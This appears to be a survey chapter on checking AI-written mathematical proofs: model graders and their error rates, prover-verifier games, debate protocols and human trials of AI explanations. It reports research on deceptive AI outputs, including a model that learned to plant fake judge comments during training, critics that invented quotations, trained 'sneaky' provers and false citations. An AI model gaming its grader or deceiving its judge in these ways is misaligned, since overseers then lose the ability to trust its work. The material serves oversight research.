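In October 2026, First Proof ran a third batch, testing five systems on ten problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil, now based on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Every solution from a harness built on Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, contained major errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a "correct" solution could still contain small, easily fixed mistakes, and that the two batches used different problems and scoring rules, so their results don't combine into one success rate.

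Wrong answers now earned negative marks. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, a system gains on average only by submitting proofs that are more likely right than wrong. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that one entry, Anthropic's Siege, left some problems unanswered. Leaving problems unanswered in this way saves referees from reading hopeless proofs.

The referees also scored writing and citation separately, and even the strongest systems were better at finding proofs than at presenting them. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

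### How a model grades a proof

A meeting of thirty specialists can't grade hundreds of manuscripts, so developers also use language models as graders. They give the model the problem and the proof and ask it to look for errors and assign a mark. The model may also get a reference solution and a rubric, which lists the points for each part of the argument. Neither exists for a new result, so the model has to grade the proof without them.

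Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models as graders. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors worth a known number of points, such as using a lemma without justifying it. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark to 58 per cent of the solutions and were within one point on 85 per cent, a closer agreement than any model achieved. Planting errors lets researchers know where they are, but planted errors may differ from those a prover makes when it can't find a proof.

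A model's judgement from a single reading can be unreliable, so developers often collect several judgements and take a vote. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring a unanimous vote makes an accepted proof more likely to be right, but a majority vote rejects fewer sound proofs. The best cheap graders matched the most advanced models on pass/fail decisions at 1 to 10 per cent of the cost.

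Ospanov and colleagues instead concentrate readings on the marks most in doubt. Their system, MABGrader, first has a model write a defence of every mark from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as judge. In each round *t* it picks one mark *g* and scores how fair its defence is, after trying each mark once. It picks the mark with the highest value of

average score of *g* + *c*√(2 ln *t* / *N*),

where *N* is the number of times it has already judged *g*, and *c* controls how much it favours marks with few readings. This raised a standard measure of agreement with experts by 26.4 per cent over an earlier system, ProofGrader.

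A step-level checker splits a proof into steps and scores each one. Some developers train networks called process reward models to do this. In one experiment in *LemmaBench* (2026), a proof passed only if every step did. Under this rule, longer proofs are more likely to be wrongly rejected. If a checker wrongly rejects 1 per cent of sound steps, a sound proof with 50 steps has a 61 per cent chance of passing (0.99⁵⁰). The checker can also miss a forgotten case, because there is no step to score.

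A grader can return its criticisms to the prover, which revises the proof and submits it again. This helps only if the criticisms are true. A grader trained only to match experts' marks can earn full reward by failing a flawed proof for an invented reason. One remedy is to train the grader to check its own criticisms by judging whether the quoted line contains the alleged error and whether that error justifies the mark. The ground truth can come from planted errors or from referees' reports. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) introduced a test that is based on the First Proof referees' reports and quotes each passage they faulted. The test contains 13 flawed proofs and only three correct ones, so it provides little evidence of how often a grader rejects sound work.

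Records of automatic votes can mislead as well. In a case described in *Viva La Vida* (2026), two models on a panel of three rejected a wrong proof on its merits. The third never reviewed it because of a technical error, but the software recorded the error as another rejection, so the stored result showed a unanimous verdict.

### How often an accepted proof is wrong

Suppose a grader catches 90 per cent of flawed proofs and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound ones. If 300 of 1,000 proofs are flawed, it accepts 30 of the flawed proofs and 665 of the 700 sound ones, so about 4 per cent of the accepted proofs are flawed. If 800 of the 1,000 are flawed, the same grader, with the same error rates, accepts 80 flawed proofs and 190 sound ones, so about 30 per cent of the accepted proofs are flawed.

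In general, if *f* is the share of submissions that are flawed, *a* the rate at which the grader accepts flawed proofs and *r* the rate at which it rejects sound ones, then

flawed share of accepted proofs = *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)).

In First Proof's second batch, 22 of the 39 solutions failed. At that failure rate, about 12 per cent of the proofs this imaginary grader accepted would be flawed. The share rises as problems get harder and more attempts fail, so a grader's approval is least reliable on the hard problems people most need help with.

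LemmaBench shows the effect with real graders. The models it tested proved only 7 to 12.3 per cent of its research-level lemmas. Human experts confirmed 67 to 83 per cent of the proofs that a model grader had accepted. The wrongly accepted proofs were therefore probably only 1 to 4 per cent of all attempts, but they were a sixth to a third of the accepted proofs.

More readings help if the grader's mistakes are independent from one reading to the next. Suppose that 80 per cent of proofs are flawed and that a proof is accepted only if the imaginary grader accepts it on all three readings. With independent mistakes, one flawed proof in a thousand is accepted, and about 0.5 per cent of the accepted proofs are flawed. But if 5 per cent of flawed proofs contain an error that the grader never catches, about 19 per cent of the accepted proofs are flawed. Further readings can't reduce that share,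 and the grader rejects more sound proofs with each one.

### Optimizing against the grader

The calculation so far assumes one attempt per problem. Suppose instead that a prover cannot solve a problem but keeps submitting proofs until the grader accepts one. If each wrong proof has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent after ten attempts and over 99 per cent after fifty. Because the grader rejects every proof in which it detects an error, the proof it accepts contains an error it missed.

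Training the prover against the grader has a similar effect, because it makes the kinds of text the grader accepted more common. If the grader seldom opens cited papers, the prover can learn to cite a paper for the hard step instead of proving it. More generally, Tao cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He would use AI graders to filter journal submissions, but not to replace human referees.

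First Proof's referees found failures of this kind, such as false citations from harnesses that tried to check their citations. This doesn't prove that training against graders caused the errors, because a model could also have learned vague appeals to the literature from human papers.

One safeguard is to have a separate grader that isn't used in training or in choosing which proof to submit, and to have experts read a random sample of the proofs it accepts. Another is to ask the prover to prove false statements. BrokenArXiv, a test described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), creates these by altering results from recent papers. A model gets no points if it claims a proof and three if it identifies the statement as false. No one has to check the proofs, because any proof of a false statement is wrong.

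### Shared errors

Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review each of their agents' results. A fresh agent did not produce the work it reviews, but if it runs on the same model as the original agent, it may accept that agent's mistakes.

In the shareholder problem, for example, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used the same underlying model, and their failed proofs relied on very similar pairs of lemmas. Both cited sources that didn't contain these lemmas, and the referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's two. Someone who saw only that two systems had reached the same argument might have taken this as confirmation. ProofCouncil also used mainly this model but avoided the mistake, so using the same model doesn't always lead to the same errors.

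Developers can measure how often two graders make the same mistakes by giving both the same flawed proofs. If each grader accepts 10 per cent of the proofs and their mistakes are independent, about 1 per cent should get past both. If 8 per cent get past both, the second grader catches few of the flaws that the first misses. Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap, though they learn from much of the same literature. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement are better, such as a numerical test of a lemma or a formal proof of the step in doubt.

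### When the human answer is wrong

All these error rates depend on someone knowing which answers are right. In TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, the expert who contributed each problem also supplied the solution used to judge answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, graded only final answers. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, and a model that judged whether two formulas matched would add its own errors, so the researchers required numbers as answers instead of formulas. For example, one contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into photons in a solid. The researchers specified the particle's mass and speed and the material's properties, so that a correct formula would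 give specific values that are hard to guess.

GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly. An automated analysis of the answers then found that two questions did not specify which convention to use, so Chandra and colleagues expanded the answer key to accept answers based on different conventions.

An expert's solution can also be wrong, and such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose the expert solutions are wrong on 4 per cent of problems and the model on 2 per cent, independently. The model is then right in about two thirds of the cases where they disagree. Treating every disagreement as the model's mistake would overstate its error rate and, in training, penalize correct answers.

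Disagreements between a model's answer and the reference solution therefore need a second look. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit in which physicists first check that the question is well posed and the reference solution is correct. If both hold, they decide whether the model's answer is wrong or the grader failed to recognise a correct one.

Rechecking only the disagreements biases the audit, because it can change marks from wrong to right but never from right to wrong. It also misses problems where the answer key and the model make the same mistake, which is a real risk here because some of the experts used AI tools to solve their own problems. Auditors should also recheck a random sample of the answers that match, ideally by having another physicist solve the problem without seeing either answer.

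Comparing an argument with a human solution is also a poor way to judge it. ProofCouncil solved the heat equation problem differently from the mathematicians who had set it, and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless, but a grader looking for the steps of the human proof might have failed it.

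## Training models to give arguments that a weaker checker can test

Researchers have also tried to train models to write arguments whose errors a weaker checker can find, rather than leaving the checker to work with whatever a model happens to write. They borrowed the idea from work in theoretical computer science on how a weak checker can get reliable answers from a powerful party that may be lying.

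### Catching a liar with random questions

Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to them, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they swapped. The prover always knows if the colours differ, but if the colours are the same, even a very clever prover can only guess. Over 20 rounds, a lying prover has less than one chance in a million of answering correctly every time.

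This is an *interactive proof*. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe it as a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is valid. Two probabilities measure how good such a protocol is:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least *c*.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no prover convinces the verifier with probability more than *s*.

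In the balls example, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1/2²⁰. A protocol can start with much worse values because repetition improves them. If *c* is ⅔ and *s* is ⅓, a majority vote over 101 independent runs brings the chance of either mistake below 0.2 per cent.

Interactive proofs can also establish claims for which nobody knows a short certificate, such as the claim that Facebook contains no group of 300 mutual friends. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites Adi Shamir's theorem that a fast verifier can check any calculation that needs only a reasonable amount of memory, even one that would take exponentially long to run. The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power.

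The verifier in the example becomes almost certain that the colours differ but never finds out which ball is red, because an honest prover tells them only whether they swapped the balls, which they already knew. Computer scientists call a proof *zero-knowledge* if the verifier could have produced an equally convincing record of the conversation without the prover. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, given secure encryption, every claim with a short checkable certificate, such as a Lean proof, has a zero-knowledge proof. A company could therefore, in principle, convince mathematicians that it had a Lean proof of a theorem without revealing any of the steps, so they would know that the theorem was true but learn nothing about why.

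### A game with a deceptive prover

Shamir's theorem applies to statements with an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it fails when a calculation has to consult a black box, such as a person's judgement of whether a sentence is right. For arguments in prose, researchers have therefore tried to train provers and verifiers that come close to completeness and soundness. Anil and colleagues proposed this approach, called *prover-verifier games*, in 2021. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues ran the first large test with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

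They used grade-school maths problems with known answers. The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the prover had about 1,000 times as much computing power in its initial training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). One model played two provers, depending on its prompt. The *helpful* prover had to solve the problem, and the *sneaky* prover had to write a wrong solution that looked right. Each round of training went as follows:

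1. The researchers collected solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. They trained a fresh copy of the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. The prover received a different set of problems and a random role, and wrote several solutions to each problem.
4. The verifier scored these solutions. The researchers subtracted the average score for that problem, which left a relative score *v*, and rewarded the prover as in the table.

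| Role and answer | Reward if *v* is above 0 | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, right answer | *v* | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong answer | −*v* | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong answer | *v* | −1 |
| Sneaky, right answer | −*v* | −1 |

Even a right answer from the helpful prover therefore loses a point if the verifier finds it less convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave priority to correctness, but it worked less well. They suspect the two roles quickly developed such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

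In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. After one round, the sneaky prover wrote 5 × 9 = 36, an arithmetic error that is easy to spot. After three rounds, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the solution misreads the question by making Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times.

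### What happened to the human checkers

Kirchner and colleagues also asked human contractors to judge solutions, giving them 45 seconds for each. When the researchers trained the prover only to get right answers, it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its text later became largely unintelligible. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones.

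With the game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often right. This is encouraging because training had not rewarded the prover for being clear to people. The contractors also caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

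Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

To measure soundness, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers for at most 8,000 steps each. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Some beat a verifier with a thousandth of it until the fourth round. These tests cover only the attacks the researchers tried, while soundness in an interactive proof must hold against every possible prover.

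### The cost of legibility

Training with the game raised accuracy only about half as much as training for right answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the game-trained model at about 60 per cent and the other at about 80 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. It probably arises because the model has to use the same text to work out the answer and to present the argument. For example, solving a problem in three ways and comparing the results may help the model, but it gives a reader with 45 seconds three times as much to check.

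Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to write up the solution, and Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, only to get right answers, and then left it unchanged. A second model, the *translator*, rewrote the solver's work for a smaller verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role, while in its sneaky role it was given the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

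Either translator lost 2 points for breaking its rule about the answer, and also lost 2 if the verifier's score was not above the average for that problem. Otherwise, the sneaky translator earned the relative score *v*, while the faithful translator earned *v* if the solver had been right and −*v* if it had been wrong.

| Model | Right answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Solver before training | 9.6% |
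| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained with a similar version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator almost eliminated the loss in accuracy, as expected, since it gave the same answer as the solver 99.8 per cent of the time. The comparison with the single prover is less informative, because the prover's accuracy fell much further than in the original study, and Kim and Lee used different models and stopped its training after four rounds.

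They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and their example gives some reason for doubt. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, for a total of 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 126, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and gave the answer as 126. The faithful version is shorter than before training, but the reader has to do the addition to tell it from the false one.

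The rewards also do little to make the solver's mistakes visible. With this experiment's four translations per problem, *v* is at most about 1.7. The translator therefore loses at most 1.7 points for a convincing translation of a wrong solution, but 2 points for an unconvincing one. A translation counts as "faithful" if the two answers match, even if it doesn't describe how the solver reached its answer. It can therefore serve as a justification but not as a process account.

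### Debate about an argument too long to read

Even a clear argument may be too long for anyone to read in full. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two models argue about an answer and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. Suppose one model offers a proof with a million steps and the other disputes it. The first model divides the proof into ten parts and states what each part proves. The second picks the part it disputes, the first divides that part into ten, and so on. After six rounds they reach a single step, which the judge can check. Beth Barnes, who ran early experiments on debate, described this on the podcast AXRP (2021) as checking a whole tree of arguments by looking at one path down it.

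The same approach could work for software. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine a reviewer who claims that a function returns the wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

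### Flaws that neither side can find

This works only if Bob can tell which part contains the flaw. *Debate update*, a post on Barnes's experiments, describes *obfuscated arguments*, which both debaters know to be wrong although neither can find the faulty step.

For example, Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, so both models can detect that the claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. If the number were 8,633, Bob could find the factor 89 and pick the range that contains it. With 600 digits he can only guess, and he must guess again each time Alice divides a range. The judge will almost certainly check a range that has no factor, and Alice will win.

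Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered one reply with *doubly-efficient debate* (preprint 2023, published 2024). Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. She can't do this for the 600-digit number because there are far too many possible factors to list. If a complete argument is feasible, the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge checks only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the result as making lying harder than refuting a lie. The disadvantage is that the debaters can no longer go straight to the disputed point and leave the rest unwritten.

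The 2025 reply, *prover-estimator debate*, still lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten, but Bob now estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of picking the false one. Alice then has to choose an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob gives each of the 100 ranges a 1 per cent chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably find a bad estimate, and she loses.

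An honest Alice can lose in the same way. If a number is prime and she argues this one range at a time, Bob's small doubts about 100 ranges may add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The protocol's guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore holds only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubt about the whole. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of its authors later found and fixed the error.

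The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions. In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, gave a protocol that works for each individual question. Suppose Alice says that a claim is true because two thirds of the published papers support it, and everyone agrees that a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly on her list. Bob picks a paper at random from the list and finds a false one with a probability of at least

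(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Ten such picks catch the lie about 94 per cent of the time, without Bob needing to know in advance where it is. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, in which case Alice loses.

In general, if an argument has sensitivity ρ (4 in the first case and 50 in the second) and *d* levels, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. With three levels of 99 claims each, the bottom has 970,299 claims. If ρ is 4 throughout, checking 300 random paths catches a lie about 99 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it relies only on human judgements, without any information about how people make them.

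These results suit medicine or law, where evidence accumulates, better than mathematics, where one false step can ruin a proof. For fully formal proofs, the PCP theorem of the 1990s offers another solution. It shows how to rewrite a proof so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a fair chance of noticing an error. But like Shamir's theorem, it doesn't extend to steps that need a person's judgement.

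Chen and colleagues question whether debate needs two models. Debate assumes that the models are equally able and that one argues for the truth, which may not be realistic. They show that one prover is enough if the conclusion would still hold when a small share of the judgements behind it were wrong, because the verifier can then spot-check those judgements. This condition is close to the one Li and colleagues impose on Alice.

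### Debate in practice

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge alone set the reward, the model learned to fool it, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge, and these appeared in almost every solution by 60 per cent of the way through training.

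They then added a critic, trained from the same model, that argued against each solution. If a share *r* of the judge's votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of *r* and the critic 1 − *r*. The best accuracy rose only from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for training with an answer key. The larger benefit was stability, as accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing as training continued. This is important for a new kind of problem, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

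The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Wells and colleagues trained debaters in a similar way in 2026 and also found that the critic exploited the judge, although the solver became more accurate.

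A critic can sometimes help a judge without extra training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no difference.

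The best recent evidence with human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which collected 507 decisions from people choosing between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer. Accuracy started low because the study was designed so that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate, people still chose the wrong statement 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

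Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance.

### What the verifier must be able to do

Even a weak verifier must judge the last small step correctly. As with model graders, repeating the check can make up for random mistakes but not systematic ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models the verifier more realistically, as a person who may accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and whose mistakes may be correlated across rounds.

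There is some evidence that these methods work on problems the judge can't solve. In one pair that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge could solve only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles alone, but the critic clearly improved its verdicts. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words. When they let the solver reply to the critic during training, the solver became almost as accurate as it did with the normal judge.

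But all of these experiments used questions with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues needed the answers to train their models, as did Kim and Lee, and the others needed them to measure success. In most cases the researchers could also have checked the solutions themselves. A verifier that catches every misleading solution a prover has produced for school problems may still miss a new kind of mistake in a research proof.

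Researchers could use a proof assistant such as Lean to help test this. They could take theorems that Lean has recently confirmed and that the verifier can't prove, then train one prover to write correct proofs in prose and another to write subtly wrong ones. Lean would establish that each theorem is true, but an expert would still have to confirm which prose proofs were sound, because a proof of a true theorem can still be flawed.

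## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

Most people who read an AI system's explanation had no part in training the system and can't look inside it. They see an answer with some reasons and have to decide whether to accept it.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Two rates describe how well readers decide: how often they accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. A single overall score can hide a change in either rate. The numbers in this table are invented.

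| What readers see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct verdicts if 50% of answers are right | Correct verdicts if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Persuasive explanation | 80% | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A persuasive explanation makes readers more willing to accept any answer, whether or not it is right. If the system is right nine times out of ten, accepting more answers raises readers' overall accuracy. This looks like a large improvement in judgement, even though they miss more of the errors. A reader who accepted every answer without checking would score even higher, at 90 per cent.

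Psychologists distinguish between *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the *threshold*, how much it takes for someone to accept an answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applied this distinction to 14 AI models acting as judges. Plausible explanations reduced the rate at which the models rejected right answers by about 11 percentage points, and reduced the rate for wrong answers by a similar amount. The explanations lowered the models' threshold but did not clearly change their discrimination on average.

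### Exam problems beyond the reader's reach

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem, so they recruited 125 high-school graduates online. They gave each participant eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The model DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of the problems wrongly. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

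Each participant saw one of five things: the answer alone, the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that another model wrote afterwards to support the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Responses that called it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 56.5% |
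| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 72.4% |

The one-sided argument got the best ratings and the worst rejection rate. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time, but their verdict was right only 56 per cent of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent of answers and their verdict was right 67 per cent of the time. But they rated the trace after giving their verdict, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

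Participants who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw the bare answer, and rejected as many wrong ones. With the summary, they accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the bare answer. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. *False trust*, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest for bare answers, at 47.3 per cent, and between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent for the explanations. Each rate in the table rests on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance. The study is stronger evidence that people's ratings are a poor guide to what helps them than that explanations do harm.

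### Logic questions and visual puzzles

The results were much better in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) paid 80 science and engineering students for each correct answer to ten questions. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. The researchers measured *recovery*, which is stricter than rejection because the student had to reject the model's wrong answer and pick the right one.

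| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong ones | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students given the model's explanations improved on both measures and were the only group to beat the model's 60 per cent. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

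The same researchers found nothing similar with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. Among 100 students, those who saw a model's answer were far more accurate than those who worked alone, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. Recovery was lowest with written explanations, at 16.2 per cent, though this difference could also be due to chance. In a smaller study, 27 students saw the answer first and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the answer and stayed about the same after the explanation (48.8 per cent), while their confidence rose only after the explanation.

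### A balanced measure

Comparing such studies is difficult because some answers are easy to judge without any explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that allows for this. A rater first judges each answer without its justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers that the rater accepted, wrong answers that the rater rejected, right answers that the rater rejected, and right answers that the rater accepted. A rater then judges the answers with their justifications, and the score is the average share of correct verdicts across the groups:

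*v*_bal = ¼ (*v*_wrong, accepted + *v*_wrong, rejected + *v*_right, rejected + *v*_right, accepted).

A rater who ignores the justifications and repeats every earlier verdict gets 0, 1, 1 and 0 in some order, for a score of 0.5. A rater who accepts everything also scores 0.5, however accurate the model is. A rater scores 1 only if every verdict is correct.

Most of the results come from AI raters, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with those of 19 students. The students judged 83.6 per cent of maths answers correctly without justifications and 80.9 per cent with them, so the justifications did little to help people who could already do the maths.

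Among the seven models tested, the more accurate ones tended to give less verifiable justifications. In one small model, training on people's preferences made flaws in the justifications of wrong answers harder to spot. Raters who had at first accepted a wrong answer to a school maths problem corrected themselves 71.7 per cent of the time with the model from before this training and 60.2 per cent of the time with the model from after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made all the model's answers more fluent, including the wrong ones.

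Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably help, but adding information did. For maths, the score rose by 0.02 to 0.08 when a model compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This didn't work consistently for factual questions, but having a stronger model mark false claims raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. That gain came from the stronger model's knowledge, which would not be available for a question that no model can answer reliably.

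### Can the reader verify the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld had already suggested a reason for such mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, and anyone can follow the line to check whether it crosses a wall. It matters little how the system found the path, as with the factors of 8,633.

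The evidence Fok and Weld collected fits their thesis well. They looked for cases where a person with AI advice did better than either the person or the AI system alone. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of 29 results from earlier studies, and the combination did better in all five. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when the advice came without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies had come out, so their survey supports the thesis but doesn't really test it.

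Many of the unsuccessful explanations showed which facts had most influenced a prediction, such as whether someone would commit another crime. A reader who learns that age counted heavily can't tell from this whether the prediction is right, but may still be reassured. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants who saw all the explanatory material followed a discriminatory model's advice 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for other participants. They were also among the most likely to call the model fair.

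The 2026 experiments are a harder test because they came later. The LSAT results fit if the explanations made checking easier, which the prompt's wording suggests. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on *every* answer choice, so a student could compare four short comments with the passage. For the visual puzzles, they asked only for the logic behind the best choice.

Fok and Weld had predicted something like this. They wrote that if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit won't help much, but the shortest paths to all three would. Even then, readers would have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit. But covering every option can't be the whole reason for the LSAT result, because the expert's set also explained wrong choices and helped much less.

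The puzzles show that an explanation can be hard to check even when everything needed to check it is on the page. A student could in principle compare a rule such as "each row adds one shape" with the picture, but turning the words back into shapes takes effort, and the model sometimes miscounted the shapes. For the exam problems, readers had the full argument but often didn't know enough physics or chemistry to check it.

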